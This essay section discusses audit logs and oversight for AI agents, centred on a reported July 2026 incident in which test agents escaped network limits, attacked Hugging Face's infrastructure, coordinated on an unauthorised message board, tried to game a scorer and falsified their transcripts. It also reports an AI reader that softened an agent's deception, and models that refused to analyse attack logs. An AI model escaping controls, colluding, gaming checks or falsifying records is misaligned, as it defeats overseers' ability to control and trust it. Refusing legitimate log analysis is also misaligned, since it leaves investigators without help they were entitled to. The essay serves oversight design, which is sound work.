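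The largest real case to date gives little reason to hope that records will deter agents from misconduct. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions named the only method allowed and warned that any other would fail. The agents also believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check, although OpenAI had not implemented that check. Many responded by looking for ways to alter the transcripts.

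A stated rule was enough in the coding experiment but not here. One likely reason is that many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method. Gans and Holden argue that disqualification, the penalty the agents expected, could deprive them only of credit for the task.

### Reconstructing the July 2026 incident

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. They had transcripts from about 1,300 agents, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of an unauthorised message board the agents had set up. Hugging Face separately analysed its own systems and counted more than 17,600 hostile actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

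| Record | What it established | What was missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | What individual agents did and the reasons they wrote down | Exact times of actions, parts lost when containers reset, and the end of some runs |
| Message board | Over 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack | Messages on other channels, and any late edits or deletions |
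| Hugging Face's analysis | The number of hostile actions and the dates | At first, whose agents they were |

The investigators could follow the chain of instructions by matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. The reasoning text indicated that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers, which a list of network connections would not have revealed.

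The gaps in the record were mostly mundane. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators estimated the timestamps and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. To estimate how much of the agents' activity on the board they had, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90%. An earlier set of messages no longer existed because OpenAI had switched to a fresh installation of the software on 6 July while fixing a security problem.

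In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record by making at least one tool call appear to run a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but its automated search had missed several, including one by the agent that founded the message board. METR found no agent that had successfully deleted earlier entries, but it could not rule this out because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that hosted it.

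Frequent checkpoints held by an outside witness would have shown whether any entries had been deleted and when each action happened, to within a few minutes. They would not have exposed the substituted commands, because detecting those requires a second recorder that runs at a lower level of the system than the agent's own tools.

Incomplete records also limit what a search can prove when it finds nothing. Hugging Face found no sign of bulk copying from its databases on the machines it examined. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this does not mean nothing left the company. With every such finding, investigators should state which logs and hours the search covered.

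Both companies had good records, but an explanation was slow to come because nobody had combined them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) writes that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was affected. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

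### Who reads, and how much they can read

A million tokens is about 750,000 words of English, which a person reading 250 words a minute would finish in 50 hours. Reading all the July transcripts would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work if they had averaged only a million tokens each, and many were several times longer. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000, or roughly $300 a transcript.

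METR reports that one of these AI readers missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The readers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description, the reader's summary did not make the deception clear. The reader was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

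*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. When set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent runs, the strongest auditor caught nearly all the runs in which an agent had gamed its test and about 80% of those in which an agent had hidden its abilities. If agents hid their abilities in 10 of a company's 10,000 runs, the auditor would flag about eight of those, along with about 500 innocent runs. A person spending 15 minutes on each flag would need about 127 hours to review them all.

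Extra monitoring can therefore make matters worse if nobody has time to review the results. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) uses an economic model of regulation to show that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. Human review still helps when it is targeted. In tests reported in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, passing only the flagged cases to people improved detection by 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

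Hall and Thompson consider the auditors they tested unsuitable where a company must catch almost every case, but very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. If an auditor with the error rates above flags 6.5% of all runs, the true share is

```
(6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%
```

This works only while the error rates stay the same, so people need to check a fresh sample whenever the company changes the agent or the auditor.

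Random sampling, like checking incomplete outside records, catches repeated violations more reliably than isolated ones. If 1% of runs break a rule, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If only one run in 10,000 does, the chance is 3%. The purchasing company should therefore read every entry for actions that could do serious damage, such as payments above $5,000 and changes to a supplier's bank details, and a random sample of the rest.

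It should also name who will read the record. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes auditing after the event, monitoring in real time, and steering, and one person can rarely do all three well. The person in finance who can judge whether $58 a unit was reasonable won't be watching at three in the morning, and the on-call engineer who can stop the agent may not know what the part should cost.

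### Rehearsing an investigation

A company can learn most of its log's weaknesses in an afternoon, before it has an incident. Somebody plants a violation in a test run, such as a second $5,800 payment, and colleagues who don't know what it is try to reconstruct it from the records. The July incident suggests several things to include:

1. Ask for the exact time of one action and the order of two others that different machines recorded.
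2. Give the AI reader a log that contains real attack commands. Tom's Hardware reports that two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs for this reason, and the company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. METR and Hall and Thompson also met refusals or blocks, so a company should have a second reader ready.
3. Decrypt an entry that is six months old, which requires finding the people who hold shares of its key.
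4. Try to run the same version of the agent again. METR wants investigators to be able to do this, The Decoder reports, and to have complete transcripts and interviews with staff. In July it could not query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. A company that rents its model should ask how long the provider keeps old versions.
5. Telephone the bank and the supplier, and see how long it takes to reach somebody who can compare their records with the company's.
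6. Measure the time from the first alert until the agent actually stops.

Acting on the record is easy to neglect. Rein links to an OpenAI report on an agent that reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 900 more actions in that time. A faster detector would have saved at most 15 minutes. Letting the person on duty pause any run without asking permission would help more, since delaying a purchase until morning, for example, does the company little harm.

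### When the answer comes too late

The theft from Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows that a permanent record can be useful but may be slow to lead to a culprit. In August 2016 a hacker moved 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $70 million, out of the exchange. According to the US Department of Justice, the hacker, Ilya Lichtenstein, went back into Bitfinex's network and deleted log files that might have identified him. He could not delete the transfers from the Bitcoin blockchain, where anyone could see which addresses held the coins.

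But the addresses carried no names. Investigators had to follow the coins through years of transfers meant to disguise their origin, until some reached accounts they could connect to Lichtenstein and his wife, Heather Morgan. A file in his online storage held the keys to most of the remaining coins. In February 2022, five and a half years after the theft, agents arrested the couple, and the department announced that it had seized about 94,000 of the bitcoin, by then worth $3.6 billion. Lichtenstein pleaded guilty the following year.

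The recovery depended on the thief having kept nearly 80% of the coins where investigators could find the keys. It also came too late to spare Bitfinex's customers, because within days of the theft the exchange had cut every account by about 36% to cover the loss, though it later compensated them.

A late discovery may be good enough for the purchasing agent's $800, because the supplier can refund it. But it can't undo the leak of a customer list or restore a deleted database that had no backup. In those cases, finding the entry can only help stop the agent from doing it again and settle who pays.

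Deterrence makes violations rarer but doesn't eliminate them. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and goes wrong once in 100,000 will go wrong about every ten days. A company can tolerate that rate for overpayments it can recover, but not for deleted databases. When even one mistake would be too many, the system has to check each action before it happens, as LogAct does. The payment service could hold any order above $5,000 until the manager signs it, and the agent should have no permission to delete the backups.
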